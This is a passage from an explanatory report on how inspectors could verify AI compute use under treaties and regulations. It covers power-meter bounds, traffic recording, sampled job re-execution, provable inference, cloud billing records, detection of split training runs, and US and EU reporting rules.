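| Added condition | What changes | Undeclared computation that remains possible, as a share of declared-format capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Declared number format confirmed | Energy per declared operation known to within 1.09 picojoules | 1.16 |
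| Declared work re-run by the inspector, at a known clock speed | That uncertainty falls to about 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work resembles the AI jobs tested | Least energy per undeclared operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| Chip in use throughout | Uncertainty in overhead falls from 41 to 31 watts | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work helps because the inspector can measure its energy use instead of allowing for the whole range of possible values. Some uncertainty remains because no two chips are identical. The researchers found that their A100s agreed to within 2–3%, and they assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, but they did not compare different chip models or cooling systems.

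The inspector also has to know the clock speed of the operator's chips. A chip's voltage changes with its clock speed, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. If the voltage can be 10% above or below normal, the energy per operation can vary by a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5. The meter does not show the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for getting a trustworthy reading of it. Without that reading, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. An antenna near the rack might eventually provide the reading by picking up the clock's radio emissions.

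The third condition makes a large difference because the operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros and computed nothing useful. When the researchers ran part of a real language model on real text, each operation took about five times as much energy, so the same unexplained power could support only a fifth as many. They tested two configurations, both from one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open model. The inspector would also have to assume that unseen work resembles these tests.

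The last condition rules out the low overhead of a cold, unused chip, because a chip that works throughout the period can't also be cold. Overhead then accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound. A trusted direct measurement of overhead would roughly halve the bound, to 0.030.

An inspector might instead assume that undeclared work uses a 16-bit format, as a lot of training does. This lowers the first figure in the table from 1.16 to 0.66, and the second from 0.34 to 0.23. The assumption is reasonable for an A100 but weaker for newer chips, because some developers already train in 8-bit formats.

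The difference between the two ends of the table would matter a great deal for a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the figures applied unchanged to 10,000 A100s, undeclared work could reach the threshold in about 320 days at 1.16 times capacity, but would take about 17 years at 0.059 times capacity. Nobody has shown that the figures apply to a cluster. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips using the chips' own energy counters, and a meter outside the building would also pick up cooling and power conversion, which would make the bound looser. With many chips, the operator can also divide the declared work among them in many ways, and the researchers have not yet worked out how that affects the bound. For now, an inspector should treat the meter as a rough check on other estimates of how much computation took place, such as one from chip-hours.

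## Checking network traffic and re-running sampled jobs

Power readings can suggest that thousands of chips are working together, but not what they are producing. The amount and timing of the data on a network cable give some more evidence about the job. If the operator also keeps a full recording of this traffic, the inspector can later have individual jobs re-run to check whether they were what the operator declared.

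### Traffic between chips

A 70-billion-weight model produces 140 gigabytes of gradients at every training step, and these have to cross the links between groups of chips. An inspector counting bytes on those links would expect a burst of about the same size at each step. By seeing which links carry the burst, the inspector can also tell which machines are working together, and so how large the run is.

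Inference usually sends less data between machines than training does. If a service splits the same model between two machines, the first passes on about 16 kilobytes per token, so 10,000 tokens a second need only about 160 megabytes a second. The gap can narrow if the service processes long prompts, because it then handles far more tokens, or if it runs a mixture-of-experts model with its experts on different chips, which may send data across the network at every layer. These comparisons are based on how the jobs work, not on measured detection rates like those for power.

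Encryption hides the content of traffic but not its volume or timing. A single encrypted transfer of 140 gigabytes could be a set of gradients, a backup, or a copy of the finished model, which is the same size as its gradients when both are stored in a 16-bit format. If the transfer repeats every few seconds, it is most likely gradients, but the inspector still can't tell which model is being trained or whether the rules allow that training run.

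Even unencrypted traffic between chips is hard for inspectors to use. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* notes that these links are sensitive to delay and cost more to tap than links to the outside world because they carry much more data. Most of that data is intermediate results, from which inspectors can learn little without a record of the text the chips were processing.

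### Links too slow for training

An inspector could also limit the traffic instead of interpreting it, an approach Scher and Thiergart explored in 2024. Networking equipment outside the chips would cap bandwidth at a level that allows inference but makes large-scale training impractical.

Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips could make training impractical while still allowing inference, because gradients are so much bigger than text. Suppose each group is large enough to run a model and has fast internal links, but can send only 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) a second to other groups. A chatbot that streams its answers wraps each token in about 200 bytes of formatting (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*), so the link could carry about 60,000 tokens a second. Sending 140 gigabytes of gradients, which training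 would need to do at every step, would take more than three hours.

The cap doesn't hinder training when a model is small enough to train inside one group. Developers can also reduce the cap's effect by exchanging updates less often, as some published training methods do. If the chips exchanged updates once every 500 steps and each step took six seconds, they would compute for 50 minutes and then wait about three hours. Compressing the updates to a quarter of their size would cut the wait to about 47 minutes, leaving training slow but no longer impractical.

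Reinforcement learning runs into the same cap whenever it sends new weights to the chips that generate the model's attempts. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping these chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a new version of the model before it finished uploading. An honest service would have to reload its approved weights after each wipe. The post's guess is that this measure alone would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it, unless AI greatly speeds up their research. Nobody has tested that guess against developers with a strong reason to prove it wrong.

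### Repeating a job to see whether it matches

A cap limits what the chips can do, but it doesn't show which model they ran. An inspector can check that by having a sample of jobs rerun.

The method depends on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file. An operator can therefore give an inspector the hash of a secret record today and reveal the record later, and the inspector will know that it is the same one. The check then goes as follows:

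1. The operator keeps a record of every job, including its inputs, outputs, code, weights and settings. The inspector receives only the hashes.
2. Once the hashes are in, the inspector picks some of the records at random.
3. The operator loads those records into an isolated set of machines inside its own data centre. The machines recalculate the hashes to confirm that nothing has changed.
4. The machines run the declared code and weights on the recorded inputs, and compare the results with the recorded outputs.
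5. They check the job against the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
6. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The inspector never sees the weights or the customers' text. This answers much of the objection to kernel traces.

If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails the check. If the repeated job gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the job, but a technical fault may also have caused the difference, so Cankaya treats it as a reason to investigate.

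Honest jobs don't always repeat exactly. Computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That can change one token in the model's answer, and then the rest of the answer may change too. An inspector could accept small differences, but a dishonest operator could use that leeway to hide messages in its choice of tokens. The alternative is to fix the order of the arithmetic. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that does this with 32-bit numbers and gets identical results on several NVIDIA GPUs.

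Finding a machine that both sides trust is also hard. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Confidential computing does not solve the problem between rival states, because each would have to trust the vendor to resist both its own government and foreign ones. In Cankaya's design, each side brings its own machine, both machines receive the same records, and no verdict is released unless the two machines agree.

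### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

So far, the inspector has only the operator's word that the records describe what the chips did. An operator could run a forbidden model for its customers and submit records of an approved one.

Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this with a recording device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic as it passes. The inspector keeps the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. If the operator later submits a false record, the answers in it won't match the ones that went out to customers.

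Traffic normally arrives encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the data centre decrypts it. The device would sit just behind that gateway, where it can read the traffic. If some traffic is still encrypted there, the device hashes the encrypted version and the operator stores the keys, so that the checking machines can decrypt it after the session ends.

The device also has to stop the operator from hiding data in normal-looking traffic. Packets have header fields that can hold almost any number, and an operator could send out a secret by choosing those numbers or slightly changing the packets' timing. The device therefore rewrites the fields and evens out the timing. The new numbers have to be random, and neither side would trust the other to choose them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

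The operator also needs protection, because the inspector's equipment could leak the operator's secrets. A simple glass splitter sends the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the operator can check that it contains only correct hashes.

Storage looks manageable. A service that sends a million tokens a second at 200 bytes each produces about 17 terabytes of replies a day. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but in April 2026 they had only a design.

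The checking machines will not be able to recompute everything that leaves the data centre from what went in. The cables also carry staff logins, file transfers and readings such as chip temperatures, which no machine can recompute. The rules would have to limit how much of this data may leave. Customers' prompts are a bigger gap because they can contain any text, so the operator could use them to smuggle data in.

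### How many records to draw

Repeating every job would take about as much computing as the original service, but a random sample can be small. If a share f of the records is false and the inspector draws n of them, the chance of drawing at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, the chance that 300 random draws include at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That chance depends heavily on the share of false records but very little on the size of the pool, so 300 draws work about as well for a billion records as for a million.

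| Share of records that are false | Chance that 300 draws include one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

An operator that falsifies only 0.1% of its records has a good chance of passing one day's check. If it does this every day and the inspector checks 300 new records each time, the chance of catching it reaches 95% after ten days. Cankaya argues that this favours the inspector, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid detection every time.

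The 95% figure assumes that the operator can't predict which records will be drawn or change a record after committing to it. It also assumes that re-running a false job always reveals that it is false. If it does so only half the time, the chance of detection falls to 78%. Finally, the records should represent similar amounts of computation, since 1% of the records could otherwise hide much more than 1% of the work. An inspector can correct for this by giving bigger jobs a higher chance of selection.

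Most importantly, the pool that inspectors sample from must include every relevant record. Suppose an operator with 10,000 chips keeps perfect records for 9,000 and secretly trains a model on the rest. All 300 sampled records will pass, and sampling 300,000 would not reveal the secret training either, because the pool contains no records of it.

### Proofs in place of repetition

Cryptography may eventually make the trusted machines unnecessary. The operator would attach a proof to a model's answer, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

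Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve. With it, a provider commits to a set of weights and can then prove that those weights produced a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Commercial demand may speed up the work, since customers also want to know that they are getting the model they paid for. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting held before FlashProve's release, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

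Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. A single H100 produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second, or about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

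According to Anthropic, proving inference with FlashProve still takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the overhead per GPU was about 72 times across runs and about 94 times under the heaviest load, compared with a standard inference program running the same model on eight H100s. Checking a proof takes much less computation. The proof for a request of about 1,000 tokens is 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

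Proving every answer would take too much GPU time, but an operator could prove a sample. If a service handles a million requests of similar size a day, proving 300 of them would add between 2% and 3% to its GPU time. With 1,024 tokens per request, one H100 could produce the 300 proofs in about 47 minutes. Cankaya's design allows sampled proofs to replace the isolated machines once the proofs are mature enough.

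Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol's main security properties. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same protocol, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

### What else the chips were doing

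Even a perfect proof shows only that certain weights produced the answer it comes with. It doesn't show what the same chip did a minute later or what the chip beside it was doing. Repeating a job has the same limit. An inspector can use either method to confirm that a declared job is genuine, but needs other evidence to rule out undeclared ones.

The boundary recording makes it hard to get the results of secret training out of the data centre, though, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prevent the training itself. If an operator used the secretly trained model to answer customers, it would be sending out text that the approved model could not reproduce. To copy the weights out through the cables, it would have to hide them in permitted traffic.

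How long it would take to leak a model through a hidden channel depends on how much traffic the link carries. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes checking outputs closely enough to keep hidden channels below 0.01% of capacity. On a full link of 100 gigabits a second, a common size at the edge of a data centre, a hidden channel using 0.01% of capacity could leak a 140-gigabyte model in about 31 hours. On a link capped at 100 megabits a second, the same leak would take three and a half years. The bandwidth cap is therefore useful even if it doesn't stop the training itself.

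These checks don't work if someone can carry a disk out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards and sensors prevent this and leave the problem to others. Inspectors can also look for undeclared work directly, by testing whether a chip's memory is free or by using power readings to set an upper limit on how much extra computation could have taken place.

### Whether to verify inference first

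If a treaty allowed only inference with approved models, inspectors would not need to judge any training. Anything they could not reproduce as approved inference would have to be explained. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in starting this way and cites *AI 2040*, a plan that starts with inference and moves to verified training later.

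Inference is simpler to re-run than training. Inspectors can repeat one answer without knowing anything about the answers before it, and the same few sets of approved weights serve for millions of requests. In training, each step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so to repeat a stretch of training, the inspector needs a snapshot of the weights and the optimizer's state from just before it, along with the exact data in the right order. For a model with 13 billion weights, each snapshot would take about 140 gigabytes, so hourly snapshots would fill about 100 terabytes in a month.

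David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today, while the tools are unfinished, would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification would let them turn back on. On that view, the simplest check that can get chatbots running again should come first, and inspectors can work on checks for training during the pause.

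Lui sees some use in inference checks but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into them. Verifying training is harder, but it would let some training continue, which matters for agreements that cap training rather than ban it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The monitored range runs from a 7-billion-weight model trained on about 240 billion tokens to a 70-billion-weight model trained on about 2.4 trillion.

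Monitoring under that agreement begins by distinguishing inference from training, so an inference check would be a useful first step. But for an approved training run, the inspector would learn only that the job was not inference. They could not tell whether the run had stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP or used the approved code. The inspector would have to either trust the operator about the very jobs that the limits cover or forbid training that the agreement allows.

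Inference checks therefore fit a complete pause much better than a cap. They are also a weak basis for a pause that governments hope to relax later, unless work on training checks continues in parallel. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old records with new software, which would make relaxing the pause easier. But the operator would have to start saving training snapshots before the first permitted run, because nobody can recreate them afterwards from the traffic at the boundary.

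## Using cloud providers' records of customers and chip-hours

An inspector can learn a good deal about what chips are doing from power meters, traffic recordings and repeated jobs, but not who ordered the work. A cloud company keeps billing records of who rents its chips, or at least who claims to. It also knows how many chips each customer had and for how long, so an inspector can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. The inspector needs authority to see these records but no new equipment. The records are much weaker evidence of what the customer ran.

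### What a provider has on file

In March 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed that cloud providers act as record keepers and verifiers for regulators. As a record keeper, a provider stores information it already collects for investigators to use after an incident. As a verifier, it checks what customers tell it, much as a bank asks for evidence about an unusual payment. If a customer says it trained several small models rather than one large one, the provider checks whether the customer's usage fits that claim and refers doubtful cases to the regulator.

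| Record | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Who ordered the job? | Whether the named customer is acting for someone else |
| Payment | Who paid? | Where the money came from |
| Chip type and number | How fast could the customer compute? | How hard the chips worked |
| Start and end times | How much could the customer compute in total? | Whether the chips ran one job or many |
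| Location of the chips | Which country's rules apply to the site? | Where the customer and its owners are |
| Network layout | Which machines could share a job? | Whether they did |
| High-level usage, such as power and traffic | Is the job more like training or inference? | The model, the data and the purpose |

Banks deal with false identities by looking for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls a customer. They may also commission an intelligence report on risky customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests similar checks for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

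Billing data are harder to falsify because the provider's own systems count the hours. But a chip-hour on a bill means only that one chip was allocated to the customer for one hour, whether or not it was used. A customer who reserves 1,000 chips for a 30-day month pays for 720,000 chip-hours even if the chips sit idle for half the month.

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, told the US Commerce Department that providers can easily see a customer's chip type and chip-hours but may struggle to verify its stated purpose. At the time, customers who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate, and providers often designed large clusters for a single customer. A provider's sales staff and engineers may therefore know things about a large customer that its billing records don't show.

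Both accounts describe practice in 2023 and early 2024, and little public evidence shows how it has changed since. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) still takes its description of what providers record from *Governing Through the Cloud*. US export rules and the data that NVIDIA collects from rented chips have changed more clearly.

### From chip-hours to operations

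An inspector can turn a bill into an estimate of computation with one multiplication:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × top speed × utilisation,

where top speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the share of that speed the chips actually reach. Suppose each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of an H100, and reaches 40% of it. It then performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes

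10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

or 145 days on 20,000 chips. Heim and Egan give the example of 48,000 H100s running for 60 days, which comes to the same number of chip-hours. At the price they assumed in 2023, $5 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $350 million. A provider is unlikely to overlook a customer of that size.

The bill doesn't include utilisation, so the inspector has to assume a figure.

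| Utilisation | Chip-hours needed for 10²⁶ operations | Time on 20,000 chips | Operations performed in 69 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 139 million | 289 days | 0.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% | 93 million | 193 days | 0.75 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 69 million | 145 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 56 million | 116 days | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 28 million | 58 days | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

A wrong assumption about utilisation does the most harm near a legal limit. Heim and Egan suggest that providers set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the limit. A provider that assumes 40% utilisation would give the 80% warning after 56 million chip-hours. If the customer's chips actually run at 50% utilisation, the customer will reach the limit just as the warning is given.

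The bottom row is the most dependable because it assumes chips run at their top speed, which they can't exceed. A customer with fewer than 28 million chip-hours can't have performed 10²⁶ operations on these chips in a 16-bit format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the threshold falls to 14 million for a customer who might train in 8 bits. Bills are probably most useful for clearing customers below the relevant threshold, since an inspector can do this without knowing anything about utilisation.

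For larger customers, the provider could measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Counts of the operations performed would be better for this than the standard GPU utilisation counter. If the counter showed 98% for chips that really reached 40%, putting that reading into the formula would give an estimate of the computation almost two and a half times too high.

The assumed top speed needs checking too. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the H100's usual 16-bit speed, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

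### Why the same hours could have served customers

Suppose the customer has a model with 400 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. With 10²⁶ operations, it could train the model on about 42 trillion tokens, or use the finished model to process 125 trillion tokens for its users. Over 145 days, 125 trillion tokens is about 860 million requests a day at 1,000 tokens each, a conceivable load for a very popular chatbot. A smaller service could use the same 69 million chip-hours if its chips ran at 10% utilisation, which would be enough for only about 215 million such requests a day.

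Other records can help distinguish training from inference. Heim and Egan point out that a large training run needs one big cluster with fast links throughout, while an inference service can spread copies of its model over many small groups of chips, even in different data centres. A training cluster usually exchanges little data with the outside world, but a service constantly sends replies to many internet addresses, and its load may dip at night. Providers already meter data going in and out, and sometimes charge for it.

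Heim and Egan called these indicators early research and did not test them on providers' records. The indicators should work best when a customer uses a cluster for a single purpose. A company might serve users by day and train on the spare chips at night, and its bill would be the same as if it had done only one of the two. A cluster that generates synthetic data sends few replies to the outside world, so it could look like a training cluster even though it does only inference. A provider that collects readings from individual machines could run a telemetry classifier as a further check.

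### Joining records across accounts and providers

A limit on training applies to a model, but providers keep their records by account. Suppose a company buys 30 million chip-hours from each of three providers. At 40% utilisation, each provider would calculate 0.43 × 10²⁶ operations, well below a limit of 10²⁶, but the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁶. The company may have good commercial reasons to use three suppliers, and the hours may have gone to unrelated jobs. But no single provider can see the total, so none has a reason to ask about it.

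Financial regulators use the term "structuring" for deliberately splitting a transaction to stay below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist argue that cloud providers could detect customers who split up training runs in the same way. Each provider would flag any job with enough total computation, speed or bandwidth between machines to be part of a large training run. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest flagging jobs of about 10²⁴ operations or more. A second check would add up each customer's flagged jobs, including jobs that ran at different times and simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. If the total computation or combined speed were too high, investigators would look more closely at the customer.

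Seferis and Fist mainly argue that a developer can disguise a training job by adding activity but can't remove the computation that training requires. A developer could also stay below the limit on speed, but a frontier run would then take at least three or four years, and they expect the rest of the field to have advanced by then.

The speed limit could catch many innocent customers. A developer can spread 10²⁶ operations over three years with only about 2,600 chips at 40% utilisation, so a chatbot company with 3,000 busy chips would stay on the list for as long as it remained in business. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they expect few companies to be able to afford frontier training. But 2,600 chips is a small fraction of a frontier cluster, so the list could be much longer than they expect.

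Seferis and Fist argue for the method but did not test it on real records, so its detection and false-alarm rates have not been measured. The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each identifies its customers reliably, and that they share records with one another or with a regulator. Seferis and Fist concede that it would fail if the parts of a training run could proceed with almost no exchange of data. They considered this unproven for frontier models, but they cite experiments from 2023 and 2024, so that judgment is the part of their case most likely to be out of date.

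Heim and Egan suggest that providers compare their customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method by which two parties find the entries that appear on both lists without revealing the others. A provider would learn that a customer close to the threshold was also a heavy user elsewhere. The method works only if both providers record the customer under the same identifier. If a company rents through two subsidiaries, the match will fail unless both providers have traced the subsidiaries to the same owner.

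### What US rules require in late 2026

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed to make some of these records compulsory. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model. The bureau also wanted foreign resellers of US cloud services to run customer identification programmes.

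The trade group i2Coalition objected to part of the plan, arguing in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would spare providers from examining customers' work, but their reports would be only as reliable as the customers. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy, lists the rule as not enacted. The proposal does not appear to have become final since.

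The newer rules cover cloud customers through controls on chip exports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made exports of NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau eligible for case-by-case approval. The exporter must tell the bureau how the buyer checks its customers. It must also list any intended remote users who are in, or whose parent company is based in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't give undisclosed users the weights of models trained on those chips unless the bureau permits it.

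Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it could not import. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated providing computing capacity as outside export controls. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions.

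The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provided more than this to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

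Total processing performance is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers far smaller customers than a typical limit on frontier training would, whether they train models or only run them.

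To comply with the rule, a data centre has to know who ultimately owns each large customer and how much capacity that customer can use. Morrison Foerster adds that linked data centres count together, so a company with several sites may have to combine their records. These records could help an inspector, but both 2026 rules set conditions on chip exports, and neither creates a general duty to identify cloud customers or report their training runs.

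### Comparing the bills with NVIDIA's readings

NVIDIA gets its own usage readings from many rented chips through Fleet Intelligence, along with signed integrity evidence from the newest ones. An inspector would still need the rental company's records to learn who rented a particular chip.

The inspector could compare the bills with the chip count and usage readings to check whether the bills account for all the chips. A provider with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours to sell in a 30-day month. If its bills add up to 10 million but the readings show nearly every chip busy all month, the inspector should ask who used the other 4.4 million. The provider may have tested repaired machines, given away free trials or run its own models. A dishonest provider could also alter the usage readings, because its own machines send them. The chip count is harder to fake where the signed evidence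 is available.

### Confidentiality

Records of chip-hours can be commercially sensitive even though they contain no code or data. A rival who saw them might work out when a developer started a big training run and when it would finish. Some cloud companies develop their own models and so compete with the customers whose records they hold.

Heim and Egan expected industry to react strongly to any rule that reduced customers' privacy much further. Some providers sell confidential computing so that their own staff can't see a customer's work. Heim and Egan therefore recommended that regulators rely on broad measures that providers already have, such as chip-hours and the type of cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautions that some machine-level readings could reveal details of a customer's data. It also distinguishes keeping records from reporting them. In many cases the provider would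 store the information and release it only in response to a legal demand, while routine reports might cover only large training runs.

Restricting the scheme to the largest customers would protect most people's privacy, but it would make it harder to join the records needed to detect divided runs. Seferis and Fist would start flagging jobs at 10²⁴ operations, which would take about 700,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation and cost $3.5 million at Heim and Egan's price. Many companies that will never train a frontier model spend that much. Regulators would have to choose between collecting records on all of them and accepting that some divided runs will go unnoticed.

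### When the developer owns the data centre

A cloud bill is good evidence partly because the customer and provider have opposite interests. The customer would object to being charged for chips it never had, and the provider doesn't want to give hours away. When a developer runs its own data centre, there may be no bill. Its scheduling software records which team used which chips, but the company can edit that log. *Governing Through the Cloud* holds that large companies should not escape oversight by calling their use internal. Even if the rules covered internal use, the records would still come from the company under inspection.

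Some large clusters depend on a partnership between a cloud provider and an AI developer. Heim and Egan give the examples of Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business with Anthropic. A provider that has invested in its customer, or earns much of its revenue from it, has more reason to protect that customer than to report it. An inspector should give its records less weight than those of a provider with thousands of unrelated customers.

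When a developer runs its own site, the inspector can get some figures from other companies. The chip supplier has invoices, the utility has electricity bills, and a landlord or lender may know how many machines the building holds. If these show 20,000 chips, the developer had at most 175 million chip-hours in a year, enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation. Only the developer has a record of how it divided those hours between training and other work.

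## Auditing developers' reports of how they use compute

A developer can look up which model a job ran, what data it used, which project it belonged to and its purpose. If the developer reported these facts honestly, an inspector could tell whether a cluster running inference was serving customers or generating training text for the next model.

Developers' reports of their compute use are hard to rely on because the company under inspection writes them. Outsiders already struggle to check what AI developers publish. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and found that only 21% were directly verifiable from the information that came with them. A published table of compute use would be no easier to check unless an auditor could see the job logs behind it.

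### A report on one run or an account of every chip

Most existing law concerns individual training runs. When a run passes a threshold, the developer tells the government about that model. An account of compute would instead cover every chip-hour the developer had in a given period, including idle hours and hours spent on inference or failed experiments.

Omissions are easier to find when a developer reports all its compute use than when it reports only training runs above a threshold. In a full account, the chip-hours must add up to the number of chips multiplied by the length of the period, so an omitted job leaves a gap that an inspector can find if they know the number of chips. Under a threshold rule, a developer can leave out a training run without making its other reports look wrong.

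### What the law has required

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must disclose | To whom | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences; clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second | Training plans, security measures and safety-test results; the location and capacity of each cluster | The federal government | Nothing now; a proposed rule would have let officials ask follow-up questions |
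| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations | That a model has passed the threshold or will pass it; on request, documents that include its training compute | European Commission | The documents, and the model itself |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | The public; incidents and internal-use summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Very little about compute, because developers don't have to report how they used it |

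Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) asked for information "on an ongoing basis", but only about large models and clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed a regular schedule for this reporting. Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). They would also have had to answer the bureau's questions, according to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe. According to AGORA, companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this each quarter.

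The cluster threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A company with 60,000 of them could have trained a 10²⁶-operation model in about seven weeks at 40% utilisation. It would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

The bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The order's nearest successor is *Executive Order 14409*, which Trump signed in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order's oversight of advanced models as voluntary, without formal licensing or advance clearance. US developers therefore appear to have no general federal duty to report large training runs.

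The EU's threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs about two weeks to reach the threshold. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model, if necessary through its source code. These powers could help an investigator test a claim about one model, but the Act doesn't create a routine audit of everything a developer's chips do.

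The AI Act also treats some inference as part of training. Its preamble says that the total should cover activities meant to improve a model before release, including synthetic data generation. A job can therefore count towards the threshold even if no instrument attached to its chips could distinguish it from a chatbot service. SB 53 counts fine-tuning along with the original training run and reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

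None of these laws requires a continuing account of all compute. SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would require the largest developers to publish how they divide their compute. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*, it would also cap the share these developers use for frontier AI research, though the bill doesn't yet specify the cap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

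### Dean and Larsen's proposed log

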